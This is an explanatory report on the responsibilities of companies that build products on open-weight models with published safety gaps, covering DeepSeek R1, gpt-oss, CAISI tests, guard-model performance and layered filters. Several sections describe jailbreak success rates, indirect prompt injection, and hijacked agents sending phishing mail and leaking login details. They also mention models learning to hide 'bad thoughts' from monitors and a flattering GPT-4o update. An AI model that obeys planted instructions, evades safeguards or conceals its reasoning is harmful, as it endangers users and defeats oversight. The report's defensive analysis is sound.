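# Duties of application builders who deploy open AI models with known safety gaps

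## Open models, application builders and published safety gaps

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download and run. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to what a person types. Producing them takes far more money and computing power than using them, so many companies build products on a model that someone else trained. They download the weights, write an interface and some instructions, and sell the result under their own name. Often the model's developer or an outside tester has already published what the model does badly. The company then needs to know what it must add to the model before selling the product, and who pays when the product harms someone.

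People often call these models "open source", which overstates how much their developers share. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that many releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. But a product builder can run the model with the weights alone, and can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data.

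Building on open models is now ordinary commercial practice. In Mozilla's survey of more than 950 developers for its 2026 *State of Open Source AI* report, 79% used open models and 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Respondents ranked cost and privacy highest among their reasons for choosing a model. A company that runs the weights on its own machines does not have to send its customers' data to another firm. In September 2026, Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were open-weight models from Chinese developers.

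### Who controls what

Several parties stand between the training of a model and the person who reads its answers.

| Party | What it does | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the base model (the model underneath a product) and releases it | Training, testing, documentation, licence, the decision to release |
| Host | Offers the weights for download, or runs the model for others | Which models it lists or removes; if it runs the model, also who may use it |
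| Integrator | Builds a product on the base model and sells it under its own name | Instructions, filters, data, tools, logs, and the points where a person must approve |
| Deployer | Uses the finished product in its own work, as a hospital might | Which staff use it, for which tasks, and who checks the output |
| User | Puts questions to the product | What to ask, and what to do with the answer |

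The EU AI Act defines "deployer", and its term "provider" usually covers the integrator of a product. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, adds a layer of "adapters", who fine-tune a model and pass it on. It also notes that one company may occupy several layers at once. A host that runs the model for its customers can monitor their use and enforce its terms, but one that only offers files for download, as Hugging Face does for most of its models, generally cannot know what happens to them afterwards.

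Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that responsibility should follow this division of control. Buytaert makes the developer responsible for training and release decisions, and the company that builds the product responsible for permissions and deployment, including what data the system can reach, which actions need human approval and what gets logged. Buytaert supports open weights, and the principle is convenient for developers who want to release models without answering for every use. It is still a good way to identify who could have prevented a particular harm. It is less helpful for dividing liability because, as Buytaert accepts, several parties may each have had a chance to prevent the same injury.

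### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off abusive accounts, update the safeguards and shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of them over that copy. The new holder can alter the model, connect it to tools and redistribute it without the developer's knowledge.

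In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. When the paper was written, gpt-oss-120b had more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering the model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

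A filter is a separate program that reads the user's question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. It is not part of the weights, so someone who downloads only the weights does not get it. Refusals come from training, so they are included in the weights. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that safeguards of this sort are much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. An integrator that fine-tunes a model therefore cannot assume that the developer's published safety results still describe the model it is selling.

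The integrator can, however, rebuild much of the protection that the downloaded model lacks. Its customers usually reach the model through its app rather than holding the weights, so it can filter, keep logs and suspend accounts, much as OpenAI can with ChatGPT users. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tells builders that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections around its hosted models. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the main controls remaining after release lie with the download platforms and downstream companies.

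Recall is the one power over an open model that nobody regains after its release. An integrator can withdraw its own app, but the developer cannot switch off apps that other companies have built with the model. In autumn 2025 Google removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her. According to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, and the removal did nothing to stop them. This account, including the figure, comes from an aggrieved party, but the removal could only have affected Google's own website.

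### Kinds of published safety gap

A published safety gap is a weakness that the developer or an outside tester has made public before the integrator sells its product. The most familiar is hallucination, where the model produces a false statement as fluently as a true one. OpenAI tested its two gpt-oss models on about four thousand short factual questions without web access. The larger model answered 78% of them wrongly and the smaller one 91%. OpenAI had expected both to do worse than its larger models because small models hold less knowledge, and it notes that web search tends to reduce the errors.

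A model may also comply with requests that it ought to refuse. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on a deliberately difficult set of conversations, and automated graders judged about 31% of its answers unsafe when users sought illicit but non-violent help. The figure for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, was 34%, so closed models can have this weakness too. However, OpenAI puts further protections around the models it hosts, while anyone who downloads gpt-oss has to supply their own.

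Products that read documents or web pages on a user's behalf are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes this as an attack through instructions embedded in content that the system retrieves. For example, an assistant that summarises email might find a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and follow it.

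Bias is harder to see in any single answer. BBQ, a common test for it, asks questions about people that are written around social stereotypes. For some questions, the accompanying text doesn't give enough information, so the right answer is that one cannot tell. The smaller gpt-oss model got 79% of these right and picked one of the people in the rest.

The last kind of gap is unsuitability for a stated use, which may not show up in any score. When Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, it said that "we never intended this to be a consumer tool or model", as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matches o3, one of its closed models, on HealthBench, a test made up of realistic health conversations. In the same passage, it cautions that neither gpt-oss model is a substitute for a doctor or intended for diagnosing or treating disease. An integrator that looked only at the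 scores would misjudge which uses the developer supports.

### Where the gaps appear, and what model cards omit

Developers publish such findings mainly in the model card, a document released with the model that states its intended uses, test results and limits. Outside testers also publish findings. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* offered 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, including coverage of misuse safeguards and indirect prompt injection. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of 24 models, and in 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. An integrator choosing a base model can look up differences of that size in a few minutes.

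Model cards are a less dependable guide. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, but only 376 had safety-specific fields. Information security was mentioned for 288 models and harmful bias for 183. These are keyword counts, which show that a topic appears in a card but not that anyone tested for it, so the real coverage is probably thinner. A model's number of downloads had practically no statistical relation to how much safety documentation it had.

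Chae and colleagues also object to what the model cards contain. Many developers offer only a general disclaimer, for instance that the model "may generate harmful content", and leave out how they tested it, which failures they saw and what kinds of attack defeated the safeguards. Such a disclaimer is too vague for an integrator to design a filter from. Developers also rarely disclose which other models influenced their own, for example by generating training data, so a downstream company cannot tell where a model's refusal behavior came from or what else the model may have inherited. A model card with so little detail is poor evidence that a model is safe, and an integrator that relies on one without running its own tests may deploy a model with safety gaps it doesn't know about.

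Publication of a weakness matters in law because it makes harm foreseeable. A company that could have read about the weakness before it sold its product will find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected the resulting injury.

### Licences and the missing warranty

The licence sets the terms on which the integrator receives the model. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, 223 came under the Apache 2.0 licence and 63 under the MIT licence, both originally written for ordinary software. They allow almost any use, including commercial use, free of charge. The developer supplies the work "as is", without warranty, and disclaims liability for damage. The Apache licence makes the recipient responsible for deciding whether the work is appropriate for its purpose. It also lets a company that redistributes the work offer its customers a warranty, but the company alone is responsible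 for that warranty and must protect the original contributors from any resulting claims.

Some developers restrict how their models may be used. Meta's Llama licence incorporates a list of prohibited uses, as do the "responsible AI" licences known as RAILs, while Google has a separate policy for Gemma. Only 106 of the 500 models came with an acceptable use policy. Such policies can be difficult to enforce. Chae and colleagues argue that a use policy placed beside an Apache licence conflicts with the broad rights the licence already grants, and that American courts have been sceptical of terms that were merely available behind a link. Özcan and colleagues mention the reported use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

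An integrator can be in breach of these licence restrictions, but it receives no promise about the model's quality in return. An integrator that has to compensate an injured customer therefore usually has no contract under which it could recover the money from the developer. Renting the same model from a host creates a contract only with the host, on the terms the host offers. None of these terms bind the injured customer, who was never a party to the licence.

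### An invented example: the medicine-advice app

A company sells a chat app about medicines to consumers in the European Union and the United States. It runs an unmodified open-weight model under the Apache licence and adds only a system prompt, which is text that its software puts before every conversation to tell the model what role to play and what to avoid. The system prompt does not check the model's answers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritise system messages over user messages, but found in testing that users could sometimes still override them.

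Before the app goes on sale, the model's developer advises against medical use and warns in the model card that the model invents facts. An outside tester also publishes results showing that the model is weak at refusing harmful requests. A user later asks the app about two drugs, gets a wrong answer, follows it and is injured.

The company is the integrator, and there is no deployer because consumers use the app directly, without going through a doctor or pharmacist. The published warnings about invented facts and medical use describe almost exactly what went wrong. The finding about refusals is less closely related to the injury, because the user asked an ordinary question and was not trying to get around the model's safeguards.

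## DeepSeek: weaknesses published while companies were building on the model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason in writing before it answers. Its MIT licence permits commercial use. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that by 24 January the model shared first place with closed models from OpenAI and Google in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

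Cloud hosts added R1 within days. Foley (2025) reported on 30 January, in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, that Microsoft already offered it in two catalogues where developers pick models to build on. In its launch post, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft told customers they would have an access key in less than a minute. It also announced smaller versions of R1 that would run directly on some Windows laptops.

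Outside testers found weaknesses nearly as quickly. On 31 January, Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reported that Unit 42, a security research group, had used basic techniques to get R1 to produce phishing emails and malware, and that the testing company Enkrypt AI had obtained harmful content in 45% of its tests. Axios added that people can manipulate American models too.

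Academic tests also found safety weaknesses in R1. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini. But the researchers suspected that a policy filter on OpenAI's service had caught some of the requests, in which case the study was partly comparing R1 with the filter rather than with o3-mini. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) avoids that problem by comparing two DeepSeek models, and R1 did worse than the older V3. A company that launched a product on R1 in the spring of 2025 could have read all of this first.

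### The CAISI evaluation

The US government published its own comparison on 30 September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its revision R1-0528, and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

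NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a test in which evaluators combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested agents, which are products that let a model act through tools such as email. It tried to divert them using the indirect prompt injection described earlier, which it calls agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. NIST's summary gives this ratio without the underlying rates, so an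 integrator can use it to help choose between models but not to estimate how often its own agent would fail.

By then the findings concerned a great many products. NIST put the rise in downloads of DeepSeek models since January at nearly 1,000%.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek published its own safety results in the same month, with a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. These results cannot have accompanied the January release, because some of the comparison figures date from April. In the article, DeepSeek rates the model's built-in safety as "moderate", comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also warns that a jailbreak could get the model to produce dangerous plans and that further fine-tuning could undo the model's protections.

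The appendix to the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the detailed results. DeepSeek wrote 560 questions in Chinese, covering 28 kinds of harm, and translated them into English. It used GPT-4o to sort each answer as safe, unsafe or refused, then repeated the test with jailbreak prompts attached to the questions. DeepSeek ran both tests on R1 alone and again with the risk control system it uses in its own service. That system checks each exchange against a list of keywords and sends suspicious exchanges to a second model, which judges whether to retract the answer.

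| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Refused, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk controls | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

The two R1 rows are for the same weights. Under jailbreaks, the controls cut unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%, almost entirely by refusing to answer. Every question in the set touches on a harmful subject, so the table does not show how often the controls would refuse a customer's legitimate question.

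As DeepSeek points out, the rows for GPT-4o and Claude include any filters their developers run, which puts R1 without filters at a disadvantage. Even so, "moderate" is a generous summary, because R1 is close to GPT-4o on plain questions but gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o under jailbreaks.

DeepSeek advises developers who run R1 in their own services to add comparable controls. It publishes the second model's full instructions for others to adapt, but only describes the keyword list. One of the eleven standards in those instructions forbids false or harmful medical advice, so the company behind the medicine-advice app could have copied a check for the kind of error that injured its user. The check might still have failed. An ordinary question about two drugs may contain none of the keywords, and the second model would have to know the correct answer to recognize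 the error.

### From a benchmark to a finished product

Results for a single model vary widely with the test. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) also tested R1-0528 and found that jailbreak prompts succeeded 39.6% of the time, compared with 94% in CAISI's test. Harmful requests without a jailbreak succeeded 30.0% of the time overall, with rates from 0% to 75% depending on the category of harm. An integrator would learn more from the category closest to its own product than from the average, although each category had only 20 prompts, so its rate is a rough estimate.

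Hijacking rates depend just as much on the choice of attack. In earlier experiments, CAISI found that a model that had resisted known attacks did much worse against new ones tailored to it. A low published rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet tried hard to hijack that model.

None of these figures describes a finished product. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, not through DeepSeek's service. The 94% is a fair warning to a company that plans to run the weights without adding safeguards. It is probably far too high for a product with filters, monitored accounts and a narrow set of tasks, judging by the effect of DeepSeek's own controls. But a product can also be riskier than its base model, because connecting the model to email or customer records creates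 ways to do harm that a question-only test cannot reveal.

Refusal rates also don't measure how often a model makes mistakes like the one that injured the user of the medicine app. The more relevant warning for that product was in DeepSeek's table of capabilities, which showed that R1 correctly answered only 30.1% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test.

Another objection is that CAISI works for a rival government. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered evaluations of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this one as a contest between American and "adversary AI", saying it "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Outsiders also cannot repeat the tests that used private benchmarks. These are good reasons to distrust the framing, and perhaps the size of the gap, but much weaker reasons to doubt that R1 was easy to jailbreak,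 because DeepSeek found the same thing in its own test, as did Microsoft, which earns money from hosting the model.

### What Microsoft and Perplexity did

Microsoft's launch post assured customers that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" (red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). But in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model card for the hosted version, Microsoft states that its own staff and outside researchers found R1 "less aligned than other models", with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. The company repeats the warning for the later revision in *DeepSeek R1 0528*. Neither the launch post nor the R1 card gives the results of Microsoft's tests. Under "safety evaluations", the card notes only that the provider has not supplied the information.

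Microsoft's main response was to filter questions and answers through Azure AI Content Safety. The filter is on by default for customers who use R1 through Microsoft's platform, but they can opt out. Microsoft also recommends that customers evaluate their own production systems and consider hiding R1's written reasoning, which may contain more harmful material than the final answer. An integrator that displays the reasoning but checks only the answer would miss that material. A company that runs R1 on its own machines gets the same warnings but not Microsoft's default filter.

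Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, set out to fix a different defect. R1 evaded questions that were politically sensitive in China or answered them with the government's position. According to eWeek, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 such topics and then trained the model further on prompts about them. It released the result as an open-weight model, R1 1776. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples covering sensitive subjects, along with checks that the model's maths and reasoning had not suffered.

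The retraining did what Perplexity intended. *R1dacted* (2025) tested the new model on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and found none of the original censorship patterns. But Perplexity's model card reports no tests on harmful requests. R1 was already weak at refusing them, and the retraining could have weakened it further. A company that adopted R1 1776 based on its card would have known that the model discussed Taiwan freely, but not whether it had become more likely to help with a crime.

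Microsoft did run that comparison for MAI-DS-R1, its retrained version of R1, which GitHub (2025) made generally available on 17 April. Microsoft trained the model on about 350,000 examples covering topics with reported biases and 110,000 examples of safe behaviour and refusal. It then tested the model on 320 queries from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Microsoft reports that the retraining cut the average rate of successful attacks by more than half, and that MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776.

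Although Microsoft had done the most to repair the weights, its model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, still puts medical and health advice out of scope. It also tells developers to add content filtering and continuous monitoring, and to use human review or automated checks in sensitive settings.

Integrators had other repaired versions to choose from. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) describes smaller R1 models retrained to recognise and refuse harmful requests. But demand for safer versions may have been low. Hugging Face's pages have shown 57,030 monthly downloads for R1 1776 and 284 for MAI-DS-R1, although the two counts may come from different months. According to OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* page, no provider on that marketplace has served MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025. An integrator that had rented the model there for its safety record would have had to find another host, run the weights itself or go back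 to a less safe model.

### Open-weight models in 2026

CAISI has continued to evaluate Chinese open-weight models, though not always for safety. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI measured five areas of capability, including software engineering and mathematics, but did not test safeguards. In July, it tested the safeguards of another model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, had released the model in June, and CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time.

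GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking far better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. The evaluators planted instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using 31 publicly known attacks, and never hijacked it. When they used an automated system that kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

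In testing, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak attached. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on flawed software and were worded without any sign of bad intent. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. An integrator that looked only at the refusals of openly malicious requests would have overestimated how well the safeguards worked.

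These findings are also relevant to the charge of partiality, since the same agency credited a Chinese model with real strengths. The comparison was still uneven. CAISI explains that it ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added safeguards, while the American models had their developers' filters switched on. It cautions that tests through hosted services might give different results. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how well each company trained its model. They are more useful to an integrator deciding whether to rent a closed model or run an open one, because only the closed model comes with its developer's filters.

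CAISI also treats its results as a lower bound on possible misuse, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals. That matters less to an integrator whose customers reach the model only through an app. Its larger problem is that published results go out of date. Z.ai reported no hijacking or safeguard results for GLM-5.2, and in August it released a successor, GLM-5.3. In late September Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, called GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. An integrator that moves from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 cannot assume that CAISI's July results still apply.

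## gpt-oss: the safeguards an application builder is told to add

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025 with a fairly frank account of their weaknesses. It called the document a model card rather than a system card because other companies would build the models into many different systems and "make and implement their own decisions about how to keep those systems safe". OpenAI warned these companies that they might need extra safeguards but gave no checklist, so they have to work out most of what to add from the test results.

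### The weaknesses OpenAI reports

Factual errors are the most obvious problem. On the short factual questions described earlier, gpt-oss-120b was right 17% of the time and wrong 78%, so it declined to answer only about one question in twenty. An integrator can't count on the model to decline questions it would get wrong. In a second test, on facts about people, the larger model answered 49% of the questions wrong and the smaller one 53%, compared with 36% for o4-mini.

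The system prompt is also a weaker control than it looks. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to give system messages the highest priority, followed by developer messages, user messages and, last, text returned by tools. It then tested the model with conflicting instructions. In one test, the system message told the model not to write "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to get the model to write it anyway.

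| Share of tests passed | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the system prompt secret | 83% | 88% | 99% |
| Withholds "access granted" until the condition is met | 78% | 64% | 92% |
| Obeys a developer's ban on a phrase | 91% | 66% | 91% |
| Resists known jailbreaks (non-violent crime) | 98% | 96% | 98% |

Both models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but they were generally worse at following the system message. OpenAI concludes that an integrator may be less able to stop jailbreaks with a system prompt than OpenAI is with o4-mini. The invented medicine-advice app has no safeguard other than its system prompt. OpenAI suggests that integrators fine-tune the model against the jailbreaks they encounter, but they would then have to test its refusals again.

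OpenAI's clearest instruction to integrators is to filter, moderate or summarise the models' reasoning before showing it to users. The models write this reasoning before they answer. OpenAI chose not to train them to make it look acceptable, because its earlier research had found that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. The reasoning may therefore contain invented facts and language that breaks OpenAI's own policies. The models label their reasoning and their final answer separately, so the software can display only the answer and keep the reasoning for monitoring.

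The choice between the two models is a safety decision. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, while the larger needs a single 80 GB graphics processor, but the smaller one scored lower on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. It scored 42.5 overall and 10.8 on the hardest conversations, compared with 57.6 and 30.0 for the larger model.

### What other developers tell integrators

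Meta is more direct in its advice for Llama models, telling integrators that they "should deploy appropriate system level safeguards". It supplies two free ones, Llama Guard to classify content and Prompt Guard to check for prompt injection. Its *Llama Protections* page recommends "thorough checking and filtering", and its *Developer Use Guide*, updated for Llama 4, covers protections inside and around the model. In an earlier edition of the guide, Meta cautioned that its smallest models, with one and three billion parameters, would not suit every use.

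Google put more emphasis on freedom when it released Gemma 4 in 2026. The launch post, Google's *Gemma 4*, offers developers "complete control over your data, infrastructure, and models" under the Apache licence. If responsibility follows control, as Buytaert argues, the integrator is also responsible for all three. According to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the release includes both instruction-tuned models and versions with only initial training. Models usually learn to refuse harmful requests during instruction tuning, so an integrator that starts from an initial version will probably have to add that protection too.

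Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, wrote its advice with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats guard models as a starting point for an integrator's own safety system. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then more widely, and finally as full weights. A staged release gives the developer time to find dangerous abilities, but it cannot show how the model will behave in someone else's medicine app.

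All of this leaves the integrator to decide which safeguards are "appropriate" and how well they must work.

### Filters on questions and answers

The simplest input filters check the user's message against a list of words. A more advanced filter is a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, usually by category, such as violence or self-harm. The integrator's software reads the label and forwards the message, blocks it or sends a prepared reply. NVIDIA, which offers Llama Guard 4 on its developer site, says integrators can use it to check the main model's inputs, its outputs or both.

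The input filter addresses the base model's tendency to comply with harmful requests. It uses extra computing, adds a short delay, and turns away some legitimate customers. It also has to classify a request without access to the model's answer, and users can disguise their requests. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found them vulnerable to requests hidden in simple encodings such as a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet.

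An output guard checks the answer instead, so it can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question. It can't check text until the model has generated it, so an app that displays answers word by word must either hold them back until the check finishes or retract something the user has already read. Answers are also harder to classify than questions, because a harmful detail may appear in several paragraphs of sensible advice.

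Most guard models apply the categories their developers chose. Others, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, apply a policy that the application builder writes. For example, a company could forbid its app to recommend a medication dose without training a new model, though the guard might still misinterpret the rule.

### How well guard models work

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 existing guard models with two of their own in 13 language settings, including Arabic and Turkish. They drew safety rules from official documents on AI and wrote requests that broke or respected each one. They then rewrote the harmful requests in professional or bureaucratic language to hide the intent, and collected borderline answers to them.

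| Guard model | Harmful plain requests caught | Harmless plain requests flagged | Harmful disguised requests caught | Harmful answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 4% | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 27% | 72% | 44% |
| BabelGuard 7B | 99% | 6% | 97% | 49% |

These cases are deliberately hard, with harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, so false alarms would probably be rarer among ordinary customers. The comparison also favours the last two models, which received the relevant rule with every message while the others relied on their built-in categories. Zhao and colleagues trained their own model, BabelGuard, on data from the same collection. Qwen3Guard did much better on an older test with general harm categories, where its F1 score on requests was 0.85. F1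 combines the share of harm caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Even so, no model in the table caught half of the harmful answers, so an integrator should be slow to assume that an output guard will catch what the input filter misses.

The false alarm rate is lower on ordinary traffic, but it varies. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.8%), and more than half of those prompts came from a set designed to provoke mistaken refusals. In *PGuard* (2026), the versions of another guard model wrongly blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of real harmless text messages and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless answers.

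Better detection often means more false alarms. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes six rounds of added training data and one change of training method. When the guard caught more disguised harmful requests, it also blocked more disguised harmless ones, and when it blocked fewer harmless ones, it missed more harmful ones. Across all its tests combined, it missed 16% of harmful material and flagged 27% of harmless material. Its false alarm rate on answers was 4% on one test set and 56% on another, so an integrator can't safely assume a published rate will hold for its own customers.

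Results are often weaker outside English. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on conversations in ten African languages. Doctors, teachers, lawyers and other local experts wrote difficult questions, AI models turned these into conversations, and the conversations were machine-translated. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard fell from an F1 score of 97 out of 100 in English to 85 when only the conversation was in an African language, and to 78 when the safety policy was too. Qwen3Guard fell from 64 to 30 and 42 in the same two tests. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard dropped to 81 with an English policy and to 52 with a translated one, so an integrator using that model should probably keep the policy in English. Translation errors may explain part of the decline, although Abdullahi and colleagues discarded the worst translations.

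The pattern has exceptions. PolyGuard scored slightly higher in the African languages than in English, though from a low base of 58. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), a study of refusals by closed models, found that 22 of 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. An integrator therefore has to test in each language it sells in, including English.

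### A worked example of layered filters

The figures in this example are invented. An app receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 200 are harmful. Its input filter catches 85% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The base model answers 40% of harmful messages and refuses the others.

Without the filter, the model would answer 80 harmful requests a day (40% of 200). The filter blocks 170 of the 200 and lets 30 through. If the filter's mistakes are independent of the model's, the model answers 40% of those 30, or 12. But the same clever wording may get past both. If every request the filter misses is also one the model answers, there are 30 harmful answers a day. The filter also blocks 1% of the 99,800 harmless messages, or 998.

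| Filter | Harmful messages that pass | Harmful answers, independent failures | Harmful answers, coinciding failures | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Catches 85%, 1% false alarms | 30 | 12 | 30 | 998 |
| Catches 85%, 5% false alarms | 30 | 12 | 30 | 4,990 |
| Catches 44%, 1% false alarms | 112 | 45 | 80 | 998 |

In the last row, the filter stops 88 harmful messages, but if the model would have refused all of them anyway, the number of harmful answers does not change. Multiplying the two published failure rates gives the correct combined rate only if the failures are independent. A better method is to run the filter and the model on the same harmful requests and count how many get past both. Overlap is a particular concern when the guard model comes from the same family as the base model, since the two may fail on the same requests.

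The calculation also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If failures are independent, a harmful message has a 6% chance of getting an answer (12 in 200). Someone who tries ten times, with the same chance each time, has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. If the app suspends the account after three attempts, that chance falls to 17%.

### Answers tied to approved sources

Filters look for forbidden content, but to reduce factual errors, the integrator has to change where the answers come from. It first collects documents it trusts and keeps them up to date. When a user asks a question, the software searches these documents for relevant passages, gives them to the model, and instructs it to answer only from them. The app then shows the source beside the answer. A stricter version checks each statement in the answer against the passages and withholds any they do not support.

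This is the closest an integrator can come to fixing the 78% error rate without changing the model, and it is consistent with OpenAI's remark that looking things up tends to reduce errors. The integrator has to pay for the documents and their upkeep, and the app will leave more questions unanswered.

The search may return the wrong passage, perhaps one about a drug with a similar name, or the model may ignore the passage and answer from memory. Automatic checks also make mistakes. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that a system that checked facts against retrieved text sometimes accepted false statements and rejected true ones, with error rates that depended on the language. Retrieval can also undo a developer's removal of hazardous material from the training data, because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, a model can still use that material when somebody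 supplies it later. A short list of vetted documents is therefore safer than a search of the open web, which may also return planted instructions.

### Limits on scope, tools and users

Scope restriction narrows the tasks, topics or users that a product accepts. An integrator can write the limit into the system prompt, but judging by the gpt-oss results, a user may easily get round it. Building the limit into the software is better, for instance with a form that accepts only the names of medicines, or a separate classifier that rejects questions on other subjects. Scope restriction is the main remedy for a model that is unsuitable for some uses. It also limits what attackers can submit, since a medicine app has no reason to accept a paragraph in cipher. However, it makes the product less versatile, and the boundary can be hard to draw, because a question about a headache may be small talk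 or a request for a diagnosis.

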